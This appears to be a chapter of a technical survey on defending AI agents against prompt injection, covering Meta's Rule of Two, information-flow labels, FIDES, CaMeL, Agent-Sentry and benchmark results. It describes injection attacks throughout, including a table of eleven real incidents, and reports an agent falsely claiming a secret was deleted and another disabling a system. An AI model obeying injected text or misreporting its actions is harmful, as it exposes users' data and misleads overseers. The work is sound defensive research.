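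The three properties can combine in eight ways, and the table shows a version of the email assistant for each. A "separate account" contains no private mail, and nobody relies on messages from it.

| A | B | C | Version of the assistant | What an outsider's text could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | drafts an email from the user's dictation | nothing, because none reaches it |
| yes | no | no | summarises a public newsletter that the user pastes in | a misleading summary |
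| no | yes | no | answers questions about mail the user wrote, with quoted text removed | nothing, because none reaches it |
| no | no | yes | sends what the user dictates from a separate account | nothing, because none reaches it |
| yes | yes | no | reads the whole inbox and answers the user, but cannot send email, save notes or open pages | a false answer, or an important message left out of a summary |
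| yes | no | yes | reads newsletters and web pages, and sends email from a separate account | spam from that account |
| no | yes | yes | reads mail only from trusted senders, and can email anyone | nothing, unless a trusted sender passes on hostile text |
| yes | yes | yes | has all five tools and the whole inbox | private mail sent to a stranger, or fraudulent messages to the user's friends |

The first seven versions satisfy the rule. The last has all three properties and needs supervision, but even a task that takes a person two minutes can easily need all three. The assistant that carried out the workshop request, for example, read a website that a stranger maintains, searched a private inbox and emailed Priya the address and the tram stop.

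### What the three designs cost the user

Meta describes an attack on a similar assistant, called Email-Bot, in which a spam email contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. Removing any one property stops the attack, but what the user loses depends greatly on which property is removed.

Without A, Email-Bot processes only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. But the user also gets no help with a first message from a customer or a new doctor, and such messages may take the most work. In the workshop task, the assistant could read Dana's message if the user trusted her, but it could not open the hall's website to find the tram stop.

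Without B, spam can still hijack Email-Bot, but there is no private data to steal. Meta's example is a bot in a test environment. This design is good for testing an email assistant, but it can't do the job people want one for, because it must not have access to the user's real mail.

Without C, Email-Bot can read everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The user keeps most of the benefit, but the checks take time and attention. For the workshop request, the user might only have to allow one email to Priya, but somebody who answers 80 strangers a day would have to read 80 drafts.

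An agent that can email Priya still communicates externally, but Meta treats C as removed once the remaining communication is useless to an attacker. Meta also treats C as removed for its hypothetical travel assistant, which reads the web and knows the user's private details. The user confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that it received from trusted sources. It may not open addresses it built itself, because it could put private details into them. A commentary on Meta's post, also called *Agents Rule of Two*, welcomes restricting the values a tool accepts in cases where the trifecta would suggest removing the tool.

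The two other designs in Meta's post restrict inputs or data. A research assistant fills in forms and sends requests across the web, so Meta runs its browser in a sandbox without the user's saved logins and limits the private information it gets beyond the original request. The user therefore can't ask it to look something up in an account. A coding agent changes an organisation's production systems, the ones that customers or staff depend on, with little human involvement. It may read only data whose authorship passes a filter, and people review the items that the filter wrongly blocks. According to the commentary, this filter probably wouldn't work well on code, because most contributions to a code project carry no signature to prove who wrote them.

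The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, suggests much the same restrictions for an email agent: only trusted senders, only part of the inbox, or only approved recipients. It describes the ban on combining all three trifecta properties as a proposed mitigation that may suit higher-risk uses, and tells deployers to weigh the loss of usability. This is weaker than Meta's "must", and probably closer to what companies will accept for a product whose selling point is that it works without supervision.

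### Private data and sensitive systems are different things

Property A describes an input, and C describes actions. B combines an input with a capability. Private data is something the agent takes in, while access to a sensitive system, such as a payment service, is mostly a matter of what the agent can do. The combination hides the fact that an outsider can cause harm in two ways:

- **Theft:** untrusted input + private data + external communication
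- **Damage:** untrusted input + the power to change something that matters

Theft requires three conditions, as in Willison's trifecta. Damage requires only two, but Meta presents them as three by splitting the power to change something that matters into access to a sensitive system (B) and the ability to change state (C).

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because it covers more than data theft, and called it the best practical advice then available. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data, and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

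Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the labels from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection but makes B much harder to assess. For example, an assistant might be unable to read the inbox but able to open web pages and send email from the user's account. Because it has no access to private data, a developer might classify it as having only A and C and let it run without supervision. A hostile page could then make it send fraudulent messages to the user's friends, which is one of the harms Meta set out to prevent. On Ayzenberg's reading, the user's account is a sensitive system, so this assistant has all three properties and needs supervision.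 The rule gives the right result only if the developer considers what a message from that account could do.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, shows how easy it is to miss such a connection. It began with a prompt injection in the title of an issue that an AI system was sorting, and it led to the compromise of Cline's production releases (Adnan Khan's account, linked in Willison, 2026, *Clinejection*). Sorting bug reports does not sound like access to a sensitive system, so to classify the agent correctly, a developer would have needed to know its effective capability, including where its influence could spread after its task was done.

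The rule can also be too strict. Suppose the assistant reads the whole inbox but can only move messages between folders and reply to the user in plain text. It processes strangers' mail, can access private data and changes state, so it requires supervision under Meta's wording. Yet it cannot leak anything, and the worst result may be a bill in the wrong folder, which the user can move back. A developer who distinguishes theft from damage could approve this design after checking that both the folders and the possible errors are harmless.

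### One inbox holds both kinds of mail

According to the commentary on Meta's post, the "BIG problem" with the Email-Bot example is how to distinguish spam, which is untrusted, from private mail, which is sensitive. The rule assumes that a developer can remove one and keep the other, but both arrive through the same tool.

Many messages contain private information and also come from untrusted sources. For example, a letter from a new clinic contains private medical information, but the assistant has never seen the sender before. A list of trusted senders would not solve this problem, because it would exclude the clinic's letter and allow a hostile newsletter forwarded by a trusted friend.

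An assistant that handles ordinary mail usually has both A and B, so the realistic choice is how far to restrict C. This matches the history Willison describes, in which vendors mostly closed the routes for sending data out. A developer who wants to allow more freedom needs a harness that tracks which pieces of data are private and which ones an outsider wrote.

The commentary also raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. According to the commentary, Meta probably meant any action that modifies something, but the question will be crucial for agents that keep notes. The answer determines whether the email assistant's `save_note` counts as C. If it doesn't, the assistant could read a hostile page in one session and save part of it as a note, then use that note in a later session with access to private mail and `send_message`. A developer who assumed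 that every note was trustworthy would count at most two properties in each session, even though the attack would have all three across the two sessions.

### Changing configuration within a session

Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, an agent starts with A and C so that it can use the internet. It then makes a one-way switch to A and B, which gives it access to internal systems and turns off communication. This is meant to keep an attack from going from untrusted input through sensitive access to an outside effect.

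The switch has to be one-way because text in the context can influence every later choice until the harness removes it, whereas the harness can withdraw a permission at any time. If the agent has read a hostile page and a private letter, turning communication back on would give the page's author a chance to obtain the letter. Communication is safe again only in a fresh context that contains no text from the old one.

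For the email assistant, this means that the order of the steps matters:

1. If the user asks for news about tram strikes and then for a list of affected appointments, the assistant can read the web first. The harness then disables `fetch_page`, `send_message` and `save_note` before the assistant opens the inbox. It gives its answer to the user as plain text, and the task is complete.
2. In the workshop task, the link is in the inbox, so private mail enters the context before the web page does. The email to Priya comes last, when the context contains both. Switching cannot help here, and the assistant needs either approval or a restriction to Priya's address.

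Many office tasks follow the second pattern, because people often ask an assistant to look something up and then tell somebody about it.

### What the rule leaves to other defences

Meta says an agent can satisfy the rule and still be insecure. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or spam, and it doesn't stop an injection from putting false information in a reply. An assistant that can only read and answer could still falsely tell its user that a supplier's bank account has changed, and the user might pay the wrong account. Meta calls the rule a supplement to established principles such as least privilege.

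Designs that rely on human approval still have its usual weaknesses. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and the Frontier Model Forum says that checking each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel and influence one another.

Some of the agents people most want run in the background, with nobody available to approve their actions. Meta expects these agents to fit the rule poorly and is researching oversight agents, AI systems that would approve actions in a person's place. Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of attacks deterministically, because an attacker's wording cannot restore a permission that the agent lacks. Oversight agents would remove the delay of waiting for a person, but they would also give up this determinism, the rule's main attraction, because an oversight agent is another model that an attacker can try to fool.

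## Controlling how inputs influence actions

The Rule of Two protects an agent by removing an input or an action. A developer can also keep both and restrict which inputs may influence which actions. The agent can then still read the newsletter and call `send_message`, but nothing in the newsletter can determine who receives an email.

### Non-interference

The strictest version of this idea is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. For an agent, it requires that two runs with the same trusted inputs produce the same protected actions, whatever the untrusted inputs contain. If t stands for the trusted inputs, x and x′ for any two sets of untrusted inputs, and P for the resulting sequence of protected actions, the condition is

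P(t, x) = P(t, x′)

Language models usually sample their output, so for most agents the two sides have to be probability distributions. The same idea works for secrets, where two runs with the same public data but different secrets must look the same to an outsider.

If the developer protects every `send_message` call, two inboxes that differ only in the newsletter must lead to identical emails. The newsletter then can't affect the emails through prompt injection or through state corruption, such as a false address for Priya, even if nobody recognises the attack.

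*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. The theorem covers agents that write their own code, and the interpreter it applies to is also the harness that calls the model. Software can therefore provide non-interference, but few useful tasks can be done under it. In the workshop task, for example, the email to Priya has to change if the hall's website, an untrusted input, names a different tram stop.

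Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, adds that a useful agent may disclose its user's data by design. Researchers have proposed several weaker conditions. Under the one in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), an agent's decision may depend on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, but not on adversarial content that is irrelevant to the task. This allows the agent to use the tram stop but not to follow an instruction to forward a medical letter. It does not rule out a false address for Priya, because the false address is just as relevant to the task as the true one.

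Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also present in the reference agent. Sending Priya the tram stop is therefore acceptable, because the reference agent would do it too. Dongol also gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is relatively secure if the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could misuse at the first untrusted read. Like Meta's one-way switch, this approach cannot handle the workshop task, where the email to Priya comes last. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

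Two other ways to weaken non-interference are to protect only part of an action, such as the recipient of an email but not its text, and to allow authorised exceptions. Information flow control can do both.

### Labels and the check before an action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a harness can label everything an agent handles. An integrity label marks data as untrusted (U) if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted (T) otherwise. A confidentiality label shows who may read the data. In a simple system, this label can be just public or secret, but a set of permitted readers suits email better.

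When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label that carries the restrictions of both. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is untrusted. For confidentiality, the harness allows only people who may read both pieces to read the result. If the user and the clinic may read a medical letter, and the user and Dana may read the workshop message, only the user may read a text based on both. Because nobody can say exactly which parts of its context a model used, its output gets the combined label of the whole context.

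Before a tool call runs, the harness compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A consequential call may proceed only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may proceed only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

Ordinary code makes the comparison, as in any reference monitor, so an attacker's wording can't affect it. The second rule alone doesn't stop injections, but it limits their effects. For example, an injection in a newsletter could no longer cause the agent to send the medical letter to Priya, because she is not one of the letter's permitted readers.

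Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. It covers secret data that flows directly into a call, but an outsider who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets it has read. Preventing this too would mean banning nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

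### Forwarding an invoice

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to forward the community hall's invoice to accounts@example.org. An email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, as in Costa and colleagues' tests. In the simplest design, every tool result goes straight into the context.

| Step | New item | Its label | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user's request | T, anyone | T, anyone |
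| 2 | the search result, one message from the hall | U, user and hall | U, user and hall |
| 3 | the text of the invoice | U, user and hall | U, user and hall |
| 4 | a proposed `send_message` call to the accounts department | U, user and hall | U, user and hall |

The call at step 4 breaks both rules, even though the user asked for exactly this email. The model chose the recipient with the invoice in its context, so the harness can't rule out that the invoice influenced the choice. The accounts department is also not a permitted reader.

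Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, solves the first problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In their tests, it stored a piece of data in a variable whenever its integrity label was more restrictive than that of the context. The model saw only the variable's name. For the invoice, this works as follows:

1. The search returns the message's identifier and a sender address that the mail system has authenticated, both labelled T. The subject line is U, so it goes into a variable.
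2. The assistant calls `read_message` with the identifier. The text of the invoice goes into a second variable, `#invoice`.
3. The model proposes a `send_message` call with the accounts address as the recipient and `#invoice` as the text.
4. The harness finds that the choice of tool is T, the recipient is T and the text is U. A policy for `send_message` can require the first two to be trusted and allow untrusted text, so the call passes.

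The reader rule still blocks the email, so the harness needs a controlled exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. The harness could declassify this one message, for this task only, so that it can be sent to the address the user typed. Costa and colleagues argue that if the decision to release data was made in a trusted context, one can assume the release was intentional. The invoice cannot cause its own release, because the model that chose the recipient never read it.

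If the user had instead asked the assistant to forward the invoice to the contact person named in it, the recipient's address would have been untrusted. The harness would then have had to refuse or ask the user to endorse the address.

### A model mixes all its inputs

An analyst can follow each variable through an ordinary program line by line, but a language model combines its whole context at once. After an assistant has read a dozen messages from different people, its output is labeled untrusted and perhaps readable only by the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for this problem, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

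The paper suggests three lines of research. One would replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Another would remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. The third would trace the input's influence inside the model. None of these yet provides the certainty of an ordinary label. A test that alters inputs can miss a rare phrase that triggers a payment, and so can an estimate averaged over ordinary mail.

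Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious approach, by Siddiqui and others, which finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label. The developer also has to decide how finely to label the context. For instance, a browser agent could give text from each website its own label, but one website may contain text from many authors.

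### Eleven real attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents. It classifies all eleven as breaches of secure information flow and six as breaches of least privilege.

| Attack | Where the outsider's text was | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | a message | private data hidden in a link |
| Devin, exposed ports | a website | the agent's files on a public server |
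| ChatGPT, SpAIware | a document or website | a stored instruction that sent later conversations to the attacker |
| Amp | an injected prompt | the agent changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code |
| DeepSeek | an uploaded file | a script that stole the user's login token |
| Terminal DiLLMa | input to a command-line tool | control codes that could change the clipboard or leak data |
| ChatGPT Operator | a GitHub issue | personal data copied from a logged-in site to the attacker's page |
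| Devin, secret leaks | a site such as GitHub | secrets sent out by command or web address |
| Cursor, AgentFlayer | a ticket in the Jira task tracker | project secrets or cloud credentials leaked |
| Claude Code | a code file | secret keys leaked in the names of computers to look up |
| AI ClickFix | a web page | the agent pasted a hidden command into a terminal and ran it |

The paper's table and text disagree about the other principles in three cases (SpAIware, AgentFlayer and Operator), but both count information flow for every attack, partly because it is defined broadly. In most of the attacks, private data flowed out, but in the Amp and ClickFix attacks, the main harm came from untrusted text flowing into a settings file or a terminal. Confidentiality labels alone would not have stopped those two attacks, so a defence needs integrity labels too. The researchers argue from the case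 descriptions that their principles could have prevented the attacks, but did not test this by rebuilding the agents.

### Deciding on the actions before reading untrusted text

FIDES builds on Willison's dual-model pattern. A planning model can call tools but does not read untrusted content, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. If an injection compromises the quarantined model, that model can produce a bad answer but cannot send an email. The planner passes the answer on as a variable without reading it.

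This works easily when the same sequence of tool calls completes the task whatever the data contains. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. The workshop task is not, because the next step depends on whether Dana's message names the tram stop. For such cases, FIDES lets the planner send the quarantined model a question with a restricted type of answer, such as yes or no, and read the answer. A policy may then let a yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action, because it carries at most one bit from the untrusted text. One bit is too little to contain an injected instruction, but it can still determine whether a large payment is made.

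CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the user's request into a program. As Li and colleagues at Perplexity describe it, a privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes the plan in a simplified form of Python. A quarantined model handles emails and web pages, and the system tracks data so that untrusted values cannot influence privileged operations. The program specifies which results may go to which tools, so the harness can check it line by line.

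Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) placed these designs among six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

| Pattern | How it works | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | choose "forward the latest invoice to accounts" from a menu |
| Plan then execute | the model fixes the tool calls before it reads outside text | read one message, then send one email to Priya |
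| Map-reduce | separate model calls process each item, and the system combines restricted answers | ask of each message whether it is an invoice |
| Dual model | a planner passes on variables that only a quarantined model reads | forward `#invoice` unread |
| Code then execute | the model writes a program that calls the tools | CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | the harness removes text that later steps don't need | drop the request once it has become a search |

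The patterns differ in how much the agent can adapt to what it reads. An action selector is very hard to misuse, but it could not have found the tram stop. A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle many more tasks if the model anticipates what the data might require.

### How many tasks FIDES completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

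| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The task percentages are for runs without attacks. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent, averaged over the four settings, but about 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. The checks provided the guarantee. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables.

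FIDES should be able to complete some of the lost tasks with better models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with the other model, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks rose to 16 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably handle variables even better. Other tasks are lost because of the policy itself, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

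The test also gave the labels an advantage. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use and may have to distrust more of them, in which case the agent would complete fewer tasks.

### A fixed plan can still act on false data

Suppose someone takes over the community hall's email account and sends an invoice with a different bank account number. The assistant forwards it to the accounts department as planned, and the department may then pay the attacker. Every label is correct, and the policy allows the text of the email to be untrusted.

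Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. If the user asks for a summary of three emails, one of the emails can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the planner sends without reading. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could never forward an invoice from outside.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a system that takes the labelling of individual arguments further. PACT aims to prevent untrusted content from determining arguments that carry authority, such as a recipient or a file name. It does not cover harmful text inside an argument that is allowed to contain outside text, as in the false invoice case. It also does not cover attacks that make the model choose a dangerous tool and fill in only trusted values. A screen such as PIPES can catch some false content, but it relies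 on a model's judgement.

### Agent-Sentry learns which paths are normal

Somebody has to write the policies for FIDES and CaMeL. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, instead learn from an agent's past runs which inputs normally lead to which actions. They divide tools into three groups:

- **Trusted retrieval** reads data that the system itself controls, such as contacts and drafts.
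- **Untrusted retrieval** reads data that outsiders can write, such as emails and attachments.
- **Action tools** have effects outside the agent or on stored data, such as sending and deleting email.

For each argument of a tool call, Agent-Sentry records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted retrieval or an untrusted one. A classifier compares this record with earlier legitimate runs and attacks, and allows or blocks the clear cases. For unclear cases, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and now come from a trusted source. If the case is still unclear, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

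In one test, lily.white@gmail.com was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list of approved addresses would either block the legitimate tasks or allow the attacks. Agent-Sentry can distinguish these cases because in the attack, the address came from a tool result and the user had asked only to delete a calendar event.

Sequeira and colleagues collected 126 legitimate runs and 544 successful attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The agents ran on models such as Qwen 3.5-35B and GPT-4o-mini.

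| System | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, hand-designed rules, same runs for fitting and testing | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-designed rules, new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier, new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% |

The paper's headline result is the first row. Sequeira and colleagues defend it by arguing that the policies for Progent and CaMeL were also based on full information about the tools and environments. The second row better shows how the rules handle new runs. The trained classifier did badly because it had so few training examples. On a larger set of 5,380 runs that the researchers generated themselves, it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model.

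These attacks could not adapt to the defence because the researchers replayed recorded runs, though the block rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% across three styles of injection. A more serious weakness is that Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from, and an injection might cause the model to report a false source. Agent-Sentry checks these reports against the text of earlier results, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Like a fixed plan, Agent-Sentry may also let through a forged invoice that looks just like a real one.

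### When the task requires following outside instructions

A website may tell its visitors to log in before they pay, and an agent that ignores this cannot complete the purchase. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark around such cases. It combines 60 shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, which average about seven steps, with injections to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan as it works and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. By the researchers' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so a defence can score well there by sticking to its first plan.

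The results below are for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model of its own.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

PIGuard, a filter, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Tool Filter starts by removing tools that seem unnecessary, including some that the task needs later. CaMeL writes a program from the user's request and could not adapt that program. DRIFT also starts with a plan but can revise its restrictions, and it kept more than half of the undefended agent's success rate.

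CaMeL's score of exactly zero may partly reflect how the researchers set it up. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each set of tasks. It also found that only 12 of the 60 user requests leave open which action to take. Another 30 leave open only a detail, such as an amount or a recipient, which a program can in principle fill in later. However, even a fully specified request can run into an unexpected login page.

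Progent's results depend heavily on the test set-up. Li, Wen and colleagues let it update its permissions during each task, and it completed 6.7% of the AgentDyn tasks. Sequeira and colleagues, whose test used both AgentDyn and AgentDojo, gave it one policy per agent and measured how many recorded runs it would allow. It allowed 93.7% of the legitimate ones.

AgentDyn also told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, because many agents stopped to ask. This made the defences comparable, but it ruled out the simplest way to authorise an exception, which is to ask the user. AgentDyn acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models, so the benchmark is better evidence of how much the defences interfere with agents' tasks than of how well they protect against attacks.

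A user could endorse the instruction to log in, but the harness must first identify who wrote it. The same sentence deserves more trust on a shop's checkout page than in a customer's review. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a digital signature on technical documentation could justify a less restrictive label, but warns that a signature proves a text's origin but not its safety. The paper compares the problem to a web page that loads a program from another site. The browser usually has the program's address and can run it with restricted permissions. An agent often lacks information about where an instruction came from, and it has no reliable way to follow one instruction with fewer permissions than the rest of its task.

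## When the results of actions become new inputs

An analyst can easily list a tool call as an action and its result as an input for a single step, but actions and inputs are harder to separate over several steps, because each result helps determine which source the agent reads next.

### Three steps of the loop

Let w_t stand for everything outside the agent at step t, such as the mailbox and the web, and let g be the function that produces a tool result from an action and the state of the outside world. Leaving out randomness, three steps of the loop are:

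a_1 = f(u, o_1), and then o_2 = g(a_1, w_1)

a_2 = f(u, o_1, a_1, o_2), and then o_3 = g(a_2, w_2)

a_3 = f(u, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, o_3), and then o_4 = g(a_3, w_3)

The last observation, o_4, depends on the action a_3, which depends on o_2 and o_3. Someone who writes part of o_2 can therefore affect the agent in two ways. The text stays in the context, where it can affect every later choice, and it also influences a_2 and a_3, which determine what the agent reads next.

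Suppose the newsletter's sender knows about the workshop and uses the subject line "Thursday's workshop: change of venue". The search returns it next to Dana's message, and the assistant sensibly opens the one that seems more up to date. That message links to a page with directions, and the assistant opens the page too. The sender has now written part of o_2 and all of o_3 and o_4, and the assistant has not read Dana's message.

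None of these texts contains an instruction, and every call is an ordinary read that the user would expect. Screening each tool result separately might not help, since a subject line may well announce a change of venue. To find out why Priya received the wrong address, an investigator would need a record of what each source contained and why the assistant opened it.

### Why agents need feedback

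A developer could break this chain by having the agent choose every action at the start, from u and o_1 alone. But then the assistant could not have read Dana's message, because the message's identifier first appeared in the search results. The agent also could not detect failed actions.

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six AI agents persistent memory, email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In one of the more successful episodes, an agent called Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers. Mira's first download produced a suspiciously small file of 1.9 kilobytes, which turned out to be a page asking the visitor to prove they were human. Mira reported this to Doug, tried another address that Doug suggested, and got the paper.

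A third agent, Ash, did not check its results as carefully. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner lost the setup and then found the email still in the online mailbox. Ash's report would have been a false observation for anyone who relied on it, including Ash itself at a later step.

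Feedback can also make an error worse without any attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on OpenClaw, the open-source framework also used in *Agents of Chaos*. Asked to run a basic security check, the agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system, although each call was justifiable given what came before it.

### How exposure grows with the number of reads

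Suppose each untrusted read misleads the agent with probability p. If the reads are independent, the formula for repeated attacks also gives the probability that at least one of n reads succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

| Untrusted reads | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

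The p in this formula is lower than the success rate in a security test, because most emails and web pages contain no attack. If a share h of reads contain an attack and a share s of those attacks succeed, then p = h × s. With h = 1% and s = 2%, the risk over 50 reads is about 1%. But feedback lets an attacker raise h. When the assistant follows the link in the hostile newsletter, the chance that the next page also belongs to the attacker is close to 100%.

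Independence means that the outcome of one read does not change the chances for the next. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ... (1 − p_n)

where p_i is the probability that read i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. An adaptive attacker tries to make p_i rise. One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* placed instructions in a document that Ash consulted, and Ash refused to follow them about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the document, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash's replies had become the attacker's feedback.

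The simple formula can overestimate the risk when failures are correlated. If all 50 messages contain the same text and the model always reacts to it the same way, reading all 50 is no riskier than reading one. But a text that misleads one copy of the model will probably mislead the others too.

Correlation also weakens defences that rely on a second opinion. If two agents each miss 10% of attacks independently, both will miss only 1%, but if they rely on the same evidence, both may miss the same 10%. Shapira and colleagues saw this weakness when a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on the chat service Discord. Both agents rightly rejected the message, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But they had checked the claim by asking the Discord account, where an impostor would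 have given the same answer as the owner.

### Tools that behave well at first

The calculation treats every read as a separate risk, but an agent may also come to rely on a tool because its earlier results were good. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive poisoning" for an attack that exploits this reliance. Its benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, contains 1,970 episodes adapted from five existing sets of agent tasks. In each episode, an agent makes three trial calls to an unfamiliar tool and then proposes a final call, which a defence must allow or reject.

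The harmful version of a tool has the same interface as the safe one and does damage only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, one web search tool becomes harmful if the call exports the results, turns off cross-checking and citations, and includes one of two ordinary search settings. In the matching safe episode, the call leaves cross-checking and citations on and exports nothing.

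Yan and colleagues' defence, VISTA-Guard, first summarises the trial calls by counting signs of trouble, such as warnings and identifiers that don't match. A language model trained on such episodes then receives this summary along with the details of the final call, and estimates the risk. The researchers tried six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They score each defence by

max(0, 100 − 2M − 1.5R)

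where M is the percentage of malicious calls it accepts and R is the percentage of normal calls it rejects. A defence that allows everything or blocks everything scores zero.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 11.6% | 67.6 |
| VISTA-Guard with Meta CWM-32B | 5.2% | 40.4% | 39.0 |
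| Simple word-frequency classifier, same summary | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, without training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| ToolShield | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| GuardAgent | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The scores are averages over five test splits, so they can't be calculated exactly from the percentages. The best one is also unstable, ranging from 60.8 to 100 across the splits. ToolShield and GuardAgent had no training on these episodes and were designed for other kinds of attack, so their zeros are weak evidence of how well they work against those attacks.

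VISTA-Guard's score fell to 56.9 on 9,216 episodes with types of tools absent from its training. It still accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls, but it rejected 25.5% of normal ones. The word-frequency classifier scored 50.3, so VISTA-Guard's lead shrank from 29 points to less than 7.

A more basic limitation is that VISTA-Guard needs the harmful tool to leave traces. In one sample episode, two of the three trial calls reported that a document's checksum, a number used to detect changes, did not match. Without such traces, the defence would have only the final call as evidence. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, a version that received only the final call rejected 89% of normal calls. Yan and colleagues also leave adaptive attackers and longer interactions to future work.

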